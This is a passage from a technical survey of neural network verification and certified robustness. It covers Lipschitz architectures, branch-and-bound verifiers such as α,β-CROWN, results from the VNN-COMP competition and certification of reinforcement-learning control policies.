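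SortNet clearly beats ReLU networks at the large CIFAR-10 radius but does much worse at the small radii on photographs. A plausible reason is that, at small radii, branch and bound can certify ReLU networks whose IBP bounds are quite loose, so those networks give up less accuracy. SortNet has a Lipschitz constant of 1 at every radius, whether or not the task needs it. The comparison isn't like for like, because SortNet's results are four years older and its layers are fully connected, so they don't encode which pixels are neighbours.

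### Networks designed for easy verification

Developers can also keep ordinary ReLU layers and train them to be easier to verify. A neuron whose incoming value lies between l and u is unstable exactly when l·u is negative. With 10 unstable neurons, branch and bound may have to consider about a thousand cases, and with 20, about a million. A training loss can discourage unstable neurons by rewarding positive values of l·u. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) and Tsay's penalties for unstable neurons both aim to make neurons behave the same way throughout an input set.

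Training for stability favours functions that are nearly linear close to the training images, but it does not limit how much they bend further away.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, should help IBP by removing paths that could cancel. If only 20 of the 500 paths between each input and each output survived, the formula for random weights would give a tightness of 0.28 instead of 0.056. This only suggests some benefit, because trained weights aren't random and a pruned network may lose accuracy. The certified training methods AD-CERT and CC-Dist already use a mild form of pruning: they penalise the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

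Architecture search automates the choice of layers. *DSRNA* (2020) searches for robust designs with gradient-based optimisation. Such a search can use certified radii as its score, but the score rises both when a design is more robust and when the bound is tighter for that design. Without a separate attack test, the search could discard robust architectures because its verifier computes loose bounds for them.

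### Requirements and habits

The comparisons help to separate what certificates need from what researchers happen to use.

| Feature | Does a certificate need it? |
|---|---|
| A finite, known Lipschitz constant | Yes, for every Lipschitz certificate |
| Nearly orthogonal weights | In practice, for large Euclidean radii from a product of layer constants |
| Neurons that sort or take maxima | For some simple functions in the maximum norm, if the other layers are norm-limited |
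| Shifts in place of convolutions | Only if each channel has its own filter and the filter must preserve length |
| Sorting or absolute-value activations | No; residual layers with ReLU also work |
| About seven layers | No theorem requires it; the evidence is one set of IBP experiments |

Some of these features persist out of habit. Melis and colleagues used the seven-layer network for all their models to match recent literature, and LipNeXt took its overall layout and its loss from LiResNet. Reusing designs makes results easier to compare, but it also means few alternatives get as much tuning. According to *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library that puts many 1-Lipschitz layers behind one interface, it is still an open question which combinations scale to ImageNet. A good certified accuracy for one design is therefore weak evidence against designs that nobody has tried at the same scale.

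### Does scaling weaken the pressure?

Larger networks lose less accuracy to Lipschitz certificates at small radii. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training images than generalising from them, so extra capacity should help. With generated training images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to that of ordinary networks, and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255.

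A larger network can do worse without more training data. Without the extra images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent when it grew from 64 to 256 million parameters, because the larger network overfitted. Extra data also has diminishing returns, according to the measurement that Brau and colleagues cite.

At large radii, certified accuracy is still far below accuracy under attack. The best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 classifies 74 per cent of images correctly under attack at 8/255 in the maximum norm, while SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.39 per cent. On ImageNet at radius 1, increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points to its certified accuracy. If every further doubling added the same amount, LipNeXt would need about 21 more doublings to reach 50 per cent, or two million times as many parameters. Better data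 or training could considerably reduce the scaling needed, as they have before.

Scaling makes certifiable designs more capable, but it has done less to widen the choice of architecture, so developers still have to start from one of those designs. All the networks in the LipNeXt tests have orthogonal weights and no attention, so their progress doesn't show that ordinary designs become certifiable as they grow. For networks with random weights, theory predicts that IBP bounds get looser as width and depth increase.

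## How far exact verification makes up for loose bounds

When a verifier's first bounds are too loose to prove a true statement, it can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. With enough cases, the answer becomes exact. If this always finished in an acceptable time, loose bounds would only make proofs take longer, and developers could certify any robust network.

For the network that computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y), zonotopes, CROWN and the triangle relaxation all give the range [0, 1.5] on the unit square, because ReLU(x − y) is unstable. A single split on the sign of x − y is enough to find the exact range. Where x ≥ y, the neuron is always on and the output is y + (x − y) = x. Where x ≤ y, it is always off and the output is y. Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, so the exact range is [0, 1].

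Interval bound propagation (IBP) gains nothing from this split. Where x ≥ y, it still adds [0, 1] for x − y to [0, 1] for y and gets [0, 2]. To tighten its bound, IBP needs the input set to be split instead. Five horizontal strips, each 0.2 tall, lower its upper bound to 1.2, and 100 strips lower it to 1.01, but no finite number of strips gives exactly 1. Splitting on neurons therefore needs a relaxation that tracks how neurons depend on each other.

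### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers organise the splitting by branch and bound, which Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe as alternating between tightening bounds and dividing the problem. A typical version works like this:

1. Compute bounds for the current case. If they meet the condition, close the case.
2. If they don't, search the case for an input that violates the condition. Finding one ends the whole process, because the statement is false.
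3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron. Trying them all would take too long, so verifiers use rules of thumb to estimate which split would tighten the bounds most.
4. Split the case in two, one with the neuron's incoming value v ≥ 0 and one with v ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in both.
5. Repeat from step 1 for each new case. Once every case is closed, the proof is complete.

Closing a case early, known as pruning, removes all the cases that further splits would have produced. If no case closes early, n unstable neurons lead to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Looseness still matters because tighter bounds close cases sooner.

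The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it combines branch and bound with two improvements to CROWN, both of which run on graphics processors.

The α in α-CROWN is the slope of the lower line for an unstable neuron. CROWN uses either 0 or v as this line, but any line αv with α between 0 and 1 is valid. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that α-CROWN searches over these slopes for the ones that give the best output bound.

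The β part uses the conditions that the splits create. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on y − x in the case x ≥ y. Over the whole square, the bound is 1. But x − y can't be negative in this case, so for any β ≥ 0, an upper bound on y − x + β(x − y) is also an upper bound on y − x. With β = 1, the sum is always 0, which is the exact maximum of y − x in this case. The verifier adjusts one such multiplier for each split.

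MN-BaB, another verifier that uses graphics processors, adds bounds that involve several neurons at once. This makes each case take longer to check, but the verifier may need to check fewer cases. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the verifiers used to measure the certified accuracy of trained networks.

### How long a proof can get

In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with the first proof that neural network verification is NP-complete when the question is whether some input in a given set violates the condition being checked.

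The competition includes a benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas. A version with a single output shows why this makes verification hard. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable measure how far its input is from the nearer of 0 and 1:

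dᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − 2ReLU(xᵢ − ½).

With m clauses, the output is

1 − (sum of the clause neurons) − m(d₁ + d₂ + …).

The output reaches 1 at any assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause. If no such assignment exists, the output never exceeds 0, even for inputs between 0 and 1, because rounding those inputs changes the clause neurons by no more in total than the last term subtracts. So proving that the output stays below ½ on the whole unit cube amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

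An input that violates a statement about a network is a short proof that the statement is false. If every true statement also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. A short proof here is one whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network and that a computer can check in polynomial time. Formulas can be translated into networks, so every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. Every problem in coNP can be translated into showing that a formula has no solution, so all of coNP would lie inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the reverse inclusion.

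Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If so, whatever format proofs take, some networks satisfy their conditions but have no short proof of it, and better algorithms or faster computers can't change that.

This worst-case statement doesn't imply that ordinary image classifiers are among the hard networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of the competition's SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

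It also restricts encodings rather than behaviours. If the formula has no solution, clipping the output at 0 changes nothing and lets interval bound propagation (IBP) prove the limit immediately. But proving this is as hard as the original problem.

### Results from the verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In both years, each tool ran on rented hardware of equal cost, with at most one graphics processor, and had about six hours per benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer incurred a 150-point penalty.

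The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network size | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
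|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
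| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained with MTL-IBP | seven layers | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million parameters | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Five of the image benchmarks (vision transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, Tiny ImageNet and MTL-IBP) account for 190 of the 209 unsolved problems. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table, VGG16, has no unsolved problems, while transformers about 2,000 times smaller have the most. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons unstable than changing the whole image would.

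Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. A false proof would probably go unnoticed on this benchmark, because its designers removed almost every problem with a known counterexample. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The 94 per cent isn't an estimate for networks in general, because it depends on the mix of problems in the benchmarks. Almost a third of the problems come from the sentence benchmark, whose tiny networks are easier to verify. For the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed problems that plain CROWN-style bounds could easily prove, which made those benchmarks harder.

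The entry SuperSimple gives a rough measure of how much splitting adds, because it runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 statements and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Exact verification therefore makes up for a lot of looseness on networks of this size, although the filtering of the image benchmarks exaggerates the overall gap.

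### The same architecture with different training

The CORA benchmark has 180 problems across three image datasets. Its networks share one fully connected architecture and were trained normally, with IBP or with zonotope bounds. The published totals combine the three training methods, so they don't show which method accounts for the 28 unsolved problems.

De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 is more informative, because the teacher and the student had the same architecture. Branch and bound certified most images for the certifiably trained student but almost none for the adversarially trained teacher. Attacks fail on most images for networks like the teacher, so its low score is probably due much more to searches that didn't finish than to a lack of robustness. Ordinary networks are a worse test of looseness, because small changes fool them on many images, and a sound verifier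 can't certify those images however tight its bounds are.

Even certifiably trained networks can be too hard to verify in the time available. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an IBP loss, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image to verify each network on 10,000 test images. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column adds the timeouts to certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

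| Setting | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | usual width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | usual width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | usual width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
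| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy and could be more robust than the narrower one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. A developer who ranked the networks by certificates would choose the narrower one, and a faster verifier might reverse that choice. The two networks may also differ in their training settings, so width isn't necessarily the cause. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time and left those cases undecided.

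At a radius of 8/255, the timeouts nearly disappear. Training at that radius has already made the networks easy to bound, so a stronger verifier could add at most 1.3 points.

The competition also tests different encodings of the same function. ReluSplitter, a program for generating hard problems, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the output stays the same. For example, a neuron that always passes on a value v between 1 and 3 can become

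2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v),

which still equals v but contains two unstable neurons. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and gives the rewritten ones three times as long. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, including 96 proofs. PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier that also splits, managed 70 of those proofs, and SuperSimple managed 28. Splitting can therefore make up for a bad encoding in networks with up to 625,000 parameters, but not every exact verifier does so in time.

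Incomplete verifiers can also give very different results for the same network. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested two of them on a network for handwritten digits. The faster one, based on linear programming, certified 14 per cent of images. The slower one, based on semidefinite programming (which also captures products of neurons' values), certified 22 per cent in 156 minutes. Running the faster one first, and the slower one only on the images left uncertified, certified 36 per cent in 72 minutes. The combination certified more than either verifier alone because the slower one sometimes failed to finish. The upper limit on the network's robust accuracy was 48 per cent.

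### New verifiers in 2026

Several methods from 2026 reduce either the number of cases or the looseness within each case.

Xu and colleagues reduce the number of cases by writing ReLU(v) as (v + |v|)/2. When a verifier minimises an output, a |v| term with a positive weight is V-shaped, so linear programming can minimise it without splitting. Only terms with negative weights need two cases. This removes about half the splits in the last hidden layer. The verifier also treats each earlier layer as a temporary last layer to tighten its bounds. On their benchmarks, the verifier had up to 40 per cent fewer timeouts than β-CROWN.

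Their theory also implies that mixing positive and negative weights can make exact verification easier. A verifier that computes both the minimum and the maximum of an output has to split on the negative weights for one and the positive weights for the other. With 20 unstable neurons in the last layer, ten weights of each sign give at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases, while 20 weights of the same sign give just over a million. IBP, by contrast, is tightest when paths through the network have matching signs and nothing cancels. So the weights that make exact verification easier need not be the ones that tighten IBP's bounds.

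Shmuel and Katz bound only a few chosen neurons jointly, because bounding all of them this way takes too long. They choose the neurons using the same rules of thumb that branch and bound uses to pick its next split. With this method added, the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more problems and its running time fell by 17 per cent. The tests used fully connected networks for handwritten digits, which are far smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition.

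*(DNN)²*, by Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), aims to avoid splitting altogether. It represents each neuron by a positive part and a negative part, at least one of which must be zero, and works with a matrix of all their pairwise products. It requires every entry of this matrix to be non-negative, as well as the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which gives a much tighter relaxation than the standard semidefinite one. On 100 ReLU networks small enough for an exact solver to handle, its bounds matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. The fast version of the method can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and then its bound is valid only if a separate check succeeds.

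Chiu and colleagues work with Euclidean distance, where a box drawn around a ball is a very loose bound. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Their method keeps the stretched and rotated shape that the ball takes after passing through a layer. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods, and by 27 to 63.5 per cent with branch and bound.

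This last result most directly weakens an existing preference, because the five networks were trained without Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. Until then, tight Euclidean verification had worked only on networks trained with it. The method also builds on bound propagation, which can handle networks with millions of neurons, whereas Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for earlier semidefinite methods at about 10,000. But their own tests used small image collections, and none of these four papers reports results for a network close to the size of a modern language model.

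### A preference set by the computing budget

Exact verification has widened the range of networks that developers can certify. *CTBENCH* showed that developers no longer need networks with tight IBP bounds at small radii. The network must still be one that a verifier can check in the time available, which usually means it has few unstable neurons and bounds tight enough to settle most cases early.

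More computing power only slowly increases the number of unstable neurons that exact verification can handle. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as much computing power handles only about ten more neurons. Pruning usually does much better than that, but De Palma's adversarially trained teacher remained almost entirely uncertified despite its small architecture. Better bounds help more than faster hardware when they let the verifier close a whole branch early.

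The computation also has to be repeated. A robustness proof for an image classifier covers the neighbourhood of one image, so measuring certified accuracy on 10,000 images takes 10,000 proofs. Changing the weights invalidates all of them. A few minutes per image may be acceptable for one published result but too slow for a team that retrains every week.

Much of the selection happens before a verifier runs. The transformer benchmark uses fewer layers and attention heads than usual and replaces a standard normalisation step, because full transformers are difficult to verify. Another benchmark replaces the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. A third, for database software, uses one larger network instead of a tree of small ones, because verifiers couldn't easily handle the switching between them. Each change favoured a network that was easier to bound, but the competition's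 solve rates don't reflect these changes.

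## Certified control policies

Engineers call a network a policy when it turns a state, such as a drone's position and speed, into an action, such as a motor setting. A proof about an image classifier covers a single answer, but a policy that flies a drone acts many times a second, and each action affects the next state. Developers usually train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to increase a score called the reward.

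Some certificates for policies cover a single step, for example by proving that a small sensor error can't change the action. These are now routine for small policies. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every question in the verification competition about the networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The 45 networks have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, and they advise an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to carry on. But each question concerned one piece of advice, so the proofs don't show that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart, which would require a certificate for a whole flight.

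### How errors build up over time

Reachability analysis extends bounds from one step to many. It starts with a set of possible states, encloses every action the policy could take there, and then encloses every state those actions could lead to. That enclosure of states becomes the starting set for the next step. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

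Any looseness carries over from one enclosure to the next. Suppose the possible states start as an upright square centred on the origin of a plane, and each step rotates them by 45° around the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box, so the width grows by √2 again. After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has only rotated by 450° and coincides with that square again.

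Interval bound propagation (IBP) has particular trouble with corrections, which are most of what a controller does. Let s be a drone's deviation from its target height, and let each action a move it to s + a. The height sensor can be off by up to 0.5, and the policy cancels half of the deviation it measures:

a = −0.5(s + e), with e between −0.5 and 0.5.

A drone at offset s from its target applies the correction a = −0.5(s + e), where e is a measurement error of at most 0.5 in either direction. Its next offset is s + a = 0.5s − 0.5e, so a drone that starts within 0.5 of its target stays within 0.5 forever. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds s and a separately and adds their half-widths, so a half-width of r becomes r + 0.5(r + 0.5). Starting from 0.5, the half-width reaches 1 after one step and about 57 after ten. Stronger corrections make the IBP intervals grow faster, so a policy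 that makes no corrections gets the narrowest intervals.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) illustrates its method with almost the same system, but with the policy a = s + e, which pushes the state further away. The expected reward over two steps is 6 without sensor errors, and IBP bounds it between 4 and 8. That range is exact because the state and the action rise together, so nothing cancels. IBP therefore gives exact bounds for a policy that makes the system unstable and very loose ones for a policy that stabilises it. Inside a network, it likewise gives tighter bounds when the weights have matching signs.

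Zonotopes remove this bias in linear systems because they record how the action depends on the state and can be rotated without adding error. Neural policies bring back some of the looseness because their unstable neurons can add error terms at every step. Tools that merge terms to save memory enlarge the set further.

### Steering round an obstacle

Some policies can't be certified however tight the bounds are. Suppose a drone is flying towards a pillar. Let x be its sideways position in metres relative to the pillar's centre, and let the policy output a steering command from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Any command between −0.5 and 0.5 leads to a crash. The shortest way round is to steer left when x is negative and right when it is positive.

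ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so a network that steers left on one side and right on the other must output every command from −0.5 to 0.5 somewhere in between. If its Lipschitz constant is 10 per metre, the command needs at least 0.1 metres to change by 1, so the drone crashes from a band of positions at least 10 centimetres wide. If the position sensor can be off by 5 centimetres, the band without a certificate is at least 20 centimetres wide. Raising the Lipschitz constant to 1,000 per metre can narrow the crash band to a millimetre, but no continuous policy that uses both sides can remove it.

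A policy that always steers left has no such band. It is a constant function, so even IBP can certify it, but about half of the flights take a longer route. If only continuous policies are available, requiring a certificate for every position favours this simpler and less capable policy.

Explicit switching avoids the trade-off. The rule "left if x is negative, otherwise right" never outputs a command near zero. Close to the centre, a sensor error can change the command, but both commands are safe there. The verifier has to treat them as separate cases. Any interval, zonotope or other convex set that contains both commands, −1 and 1, also contains 0, so a method that merges them will report a crash that can't happen.

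If the policy chooses afresh at every step, sensor errors can make it alternate between left and right until it hits the pillar. A policy with memory can avoid this by storing its first choice and keeping to it. This also makes verification easier, because ten independent choices give 1,024 cases, whereas one stored choice gives two. But if a network computes the stored value as a continuous function of x, the band returns, because the stored value must also pass through values between left and right.

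Randomisation works if the policy chooses randomly between the two safe commands. The probability of steering left can fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as x increases, while the command is always −1 or 1. Adding a little random noise to a continuous command doesn't help, because the command is still close to zero near the centre. A proof has to cover both possible choices, and the policy still has to remember which one it made.

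### Training policies with bounds

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL-RL, which adds a loss based on IBP to ordinary reinforcement learning. For one type of game-playing policy, the network estimates a value Q(s, y) for each action y, and the policy takes the action a with the highest value. The extra loss adds up, over all actions y,

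max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) × max(0, upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + margin).

The first factor is zero if y really is as good as a. The second is positive if a change within the radius might make y look nearly as good as a. In the obstacle example, this loss would not penalise a tie between left and right, but it would penalise bounds that let "straight ahead" overtake either of them. A policy trained with this loss can therefore keep a switch that the task needs.

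At radius 1/255, RADIAL's policy for the Atari game RoadRunner provably kept the same action in 99.4 per cent of frames. This rate doesn't measure how well a policy plays. In Freeway, a policy trained with an earlier method, SA-DQN, provably kept the same action in every frame but scored 30.0, compared with 33.2 for RADIAL and 33.9 for an ordinary policy.

These are still one-step certificates. A proof about a whole game has to cover every sequence of actions that changes to the frames could cause, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially. Oikarinen and colleagues did this only for the first 80 frames of Freeway. Elsewhere they followed a single sequence, taking the lowest-valued action the bounds allowed at each step, which gives an estimate rather than a proof. They also refuse to call their method a "certified defense", since it can't provide certificates for inputs it has not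 seen. The robustness may also be narrow. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary policies resisted some other kinds of input change better than policies trained with RADIAL or a related method.

CAROL, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, aims to certify a policy's reward over many steps. It learns a second network that predicts the next state, then propagates intervals through the policy and this model in turn. Training penalises the gap between the ordinary reward and the lowest reward the intervals allow. After training, CROWN computes tighter bounds for the certificate.

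The policies were trained against sensor errors of 0.05 to 0.075, but the certificates covered errors of only 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. Even at that size, the certified reward became poor by 10 steps for a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and by 20 for a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), while a full episode in these simulations normally lasts 1,000 steps. Errors in the learned model also build up. The experiments used an error limit that holds with probability 0.9 at each step, and the theorem's correction for model error is proportional to 1 − 0.9ᵀ over T steps, a factor that reaches 0.65 by ten steps.

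*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes instead. Its policies have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. At each training step, the method computes a set containing every action that a sensor error could cause, and the loss includes the logarithm of that set's width. This directly rewards policies whose actions change little when the measured state changes slightly.

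The resulting policies could be verified for sensor errors up to nine times larger than was possible for policies from other methods. Policies trained on attacks resisted those attacks, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary policies. The table shows how long four verification tools took on a navigation task with an obstacle to avoid.

| Tool | Ordinary policy | Set-trained policy |
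|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 seconds |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 seconds |

Some of these tools don't rely on zonotopes, so the policy seems to have become easier to bound in general, not just better suited to the relaxation used in training. But the most robust policy for a small quadrotor moved more slowly and reached its target height later, and such policies can do worse than ordinary ones when sensor errors are small or absent. Adding a second penalty, on uncertainty in the estimated future reward, and adjusting the balance between the two penalties recovered some of this performance. For the more complex walking robots, Wendl and colleagues could test robustness only with attacks, because no available tool could verify the whole system.

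### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each final branch gives an action. Its switching is explicit, and it has no neurons to relax. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural policy, concentrating on states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

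VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that matched the perfect score of the neural network it imitated, on a version of Pong that represents the game state as seven numbers instead of an image. An earlier imitation method needed 7,967 nodes. Finding the exact radius within which the tree's action stays the same took under 3 seconds per state. For a comparable neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

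Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified version of Pong. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge, the paddle oscillates and may miss. The original network did not fail in this case, so the imitation had introduced the fault, although nobody could check whether the network failed elsewhere. After they added one node with a safer action, the verifier proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

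Harder tasks need larger trees. For HalfCheetah, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can't work through a deep tree by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

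### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov certificate avoids the build-up of errors by checking one step from every state in a region, instead of many steps from a few states. It uses a function V that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current state), with κ between 0 and 1.

If κ = 0.1, V falls to at most 35 per cent of its starting value after ten steps and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the system can't leave the region, this single condition proves that it approaches the goal over unlimited time.

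*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function V. During training, attacks search for states where V fails to fall as required. α,β-CROWN then verifies the trained controller and V. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box of states, but certified only the largest region of low V that fitted inside the box. The new method requires V to fall only where it is below a chosen limit, and separately requires the next state to stay in the box.

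For example, suppose each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the goal. On a square with side length 2, centred on the goal, the earlier approach certifies only the circle that fits inside, with an area of about 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. Both use the same controller and V, so the smaller region comes from how the earlier approach stated the problem.

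The condition leaves almost no room for looseness near the goal. In this example, V(next state) − 0.9V is −0.09V. At a distance of 0.01 from the goal, that is −0.000009, so a relaxation with a larger error can't confirm it is negative. Yang, Dai and colleagues therefore made the verifier split the states more readily at the goal. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides example code for such proofs with a tolerance of one millionth.

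For control problems, α,β-CROWN usually splits the box of states instead of individual neurons, and it can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. This works best with few state variables, because cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 pieces for two variables and 100 million for eight. In the 2024 experiments, verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. When the quadrotor had to estimate its state from distance measurements, the problem had eight variables and took 8.9 hours. Earlier neural certificates had handled up to about four variables.

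The shape of the region can also cause looseness. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) examines a spacecraft-docking problem from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify physical systems. The region of safe positions is an octagon, but verifiers enclose it in an upright box. Proving a speed limit requires an upper bound below zero. The bound's maximum was 23.1 over the box and −0.82 over the octagon, so the proof failed only because of the box's corners. Using the true region reduced the number of cases by a factor of up to 47 on the hardest region tested. The spacecraft has a classical linear controller, so this looseness also affects control problems without a neural policy.

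### Effects on reward and smoothness

The next table compares rewards for ordinary policies and for policies trained with IBP. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the methods start from different training algorithms.

| Method and task (attack radius) | Ordinary: no attack | Bound-trained: no attack | Ordinary: attacked | Bound-trained: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, RoadRunner (1/255) | 43,390 | 44,495 | 0 | 44,445 |
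| RADIAL, Jumper, training levels (1/255) | 8.69 | 6.59 | 6.61 | 6.70 |
| RADIAL, Jumper, all levels (1/255) | 4.22 | 3.85 | 3.90 | 3.93 |
| RADIAL, Walker2D (0.075) | 3,635 | 5,252 | 1,283 | 4,475 |
| RADIAL, HalfCheetah (0.075) | 5,566 | 4,724 | 5,179 | 4,480 |
| CAROL, Ant (0.05) | 4,052 | 5,697 | 406 | 5,362 |
| CAROL, HalfCheetah (0.075) | 7,706 | 5,822 | 2,315 | 3,962 |

Image classifiers consistently lost accuracy when trained on bounds, but policies sometimes gained reward. One possible reason is that the ordinary policies were far from the best available, so any change that steadied training could help. Another is that the policies had to meet a weaker requirement, since RADIAL limits changes in one step at a time and CAROL certifies short runs against tiny errors. The results therefore don't show how much reward policies would lose if they had to be certified for a full episode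 at the training radius.

Some of the lost reward came from skills that didn't transfer to other levels. In the games Fruitbot and CoinRun, RADIAL's policies scored 7 and 14 per cent less than ordinary policies on the training levels, but almost the same across each game's full range of levels.

Some evidence suggests that certified policies were smoother. Set-based training rewards small changes in action, and its policies had much smaller reachable sets. To make verification easier, Yang, Dai and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights, which indirectly lowers the Lipschitz constant. Their main experiments don't include a version without the penalty, so they don't show how much smoother it made the controllers or whether it reduced performance.

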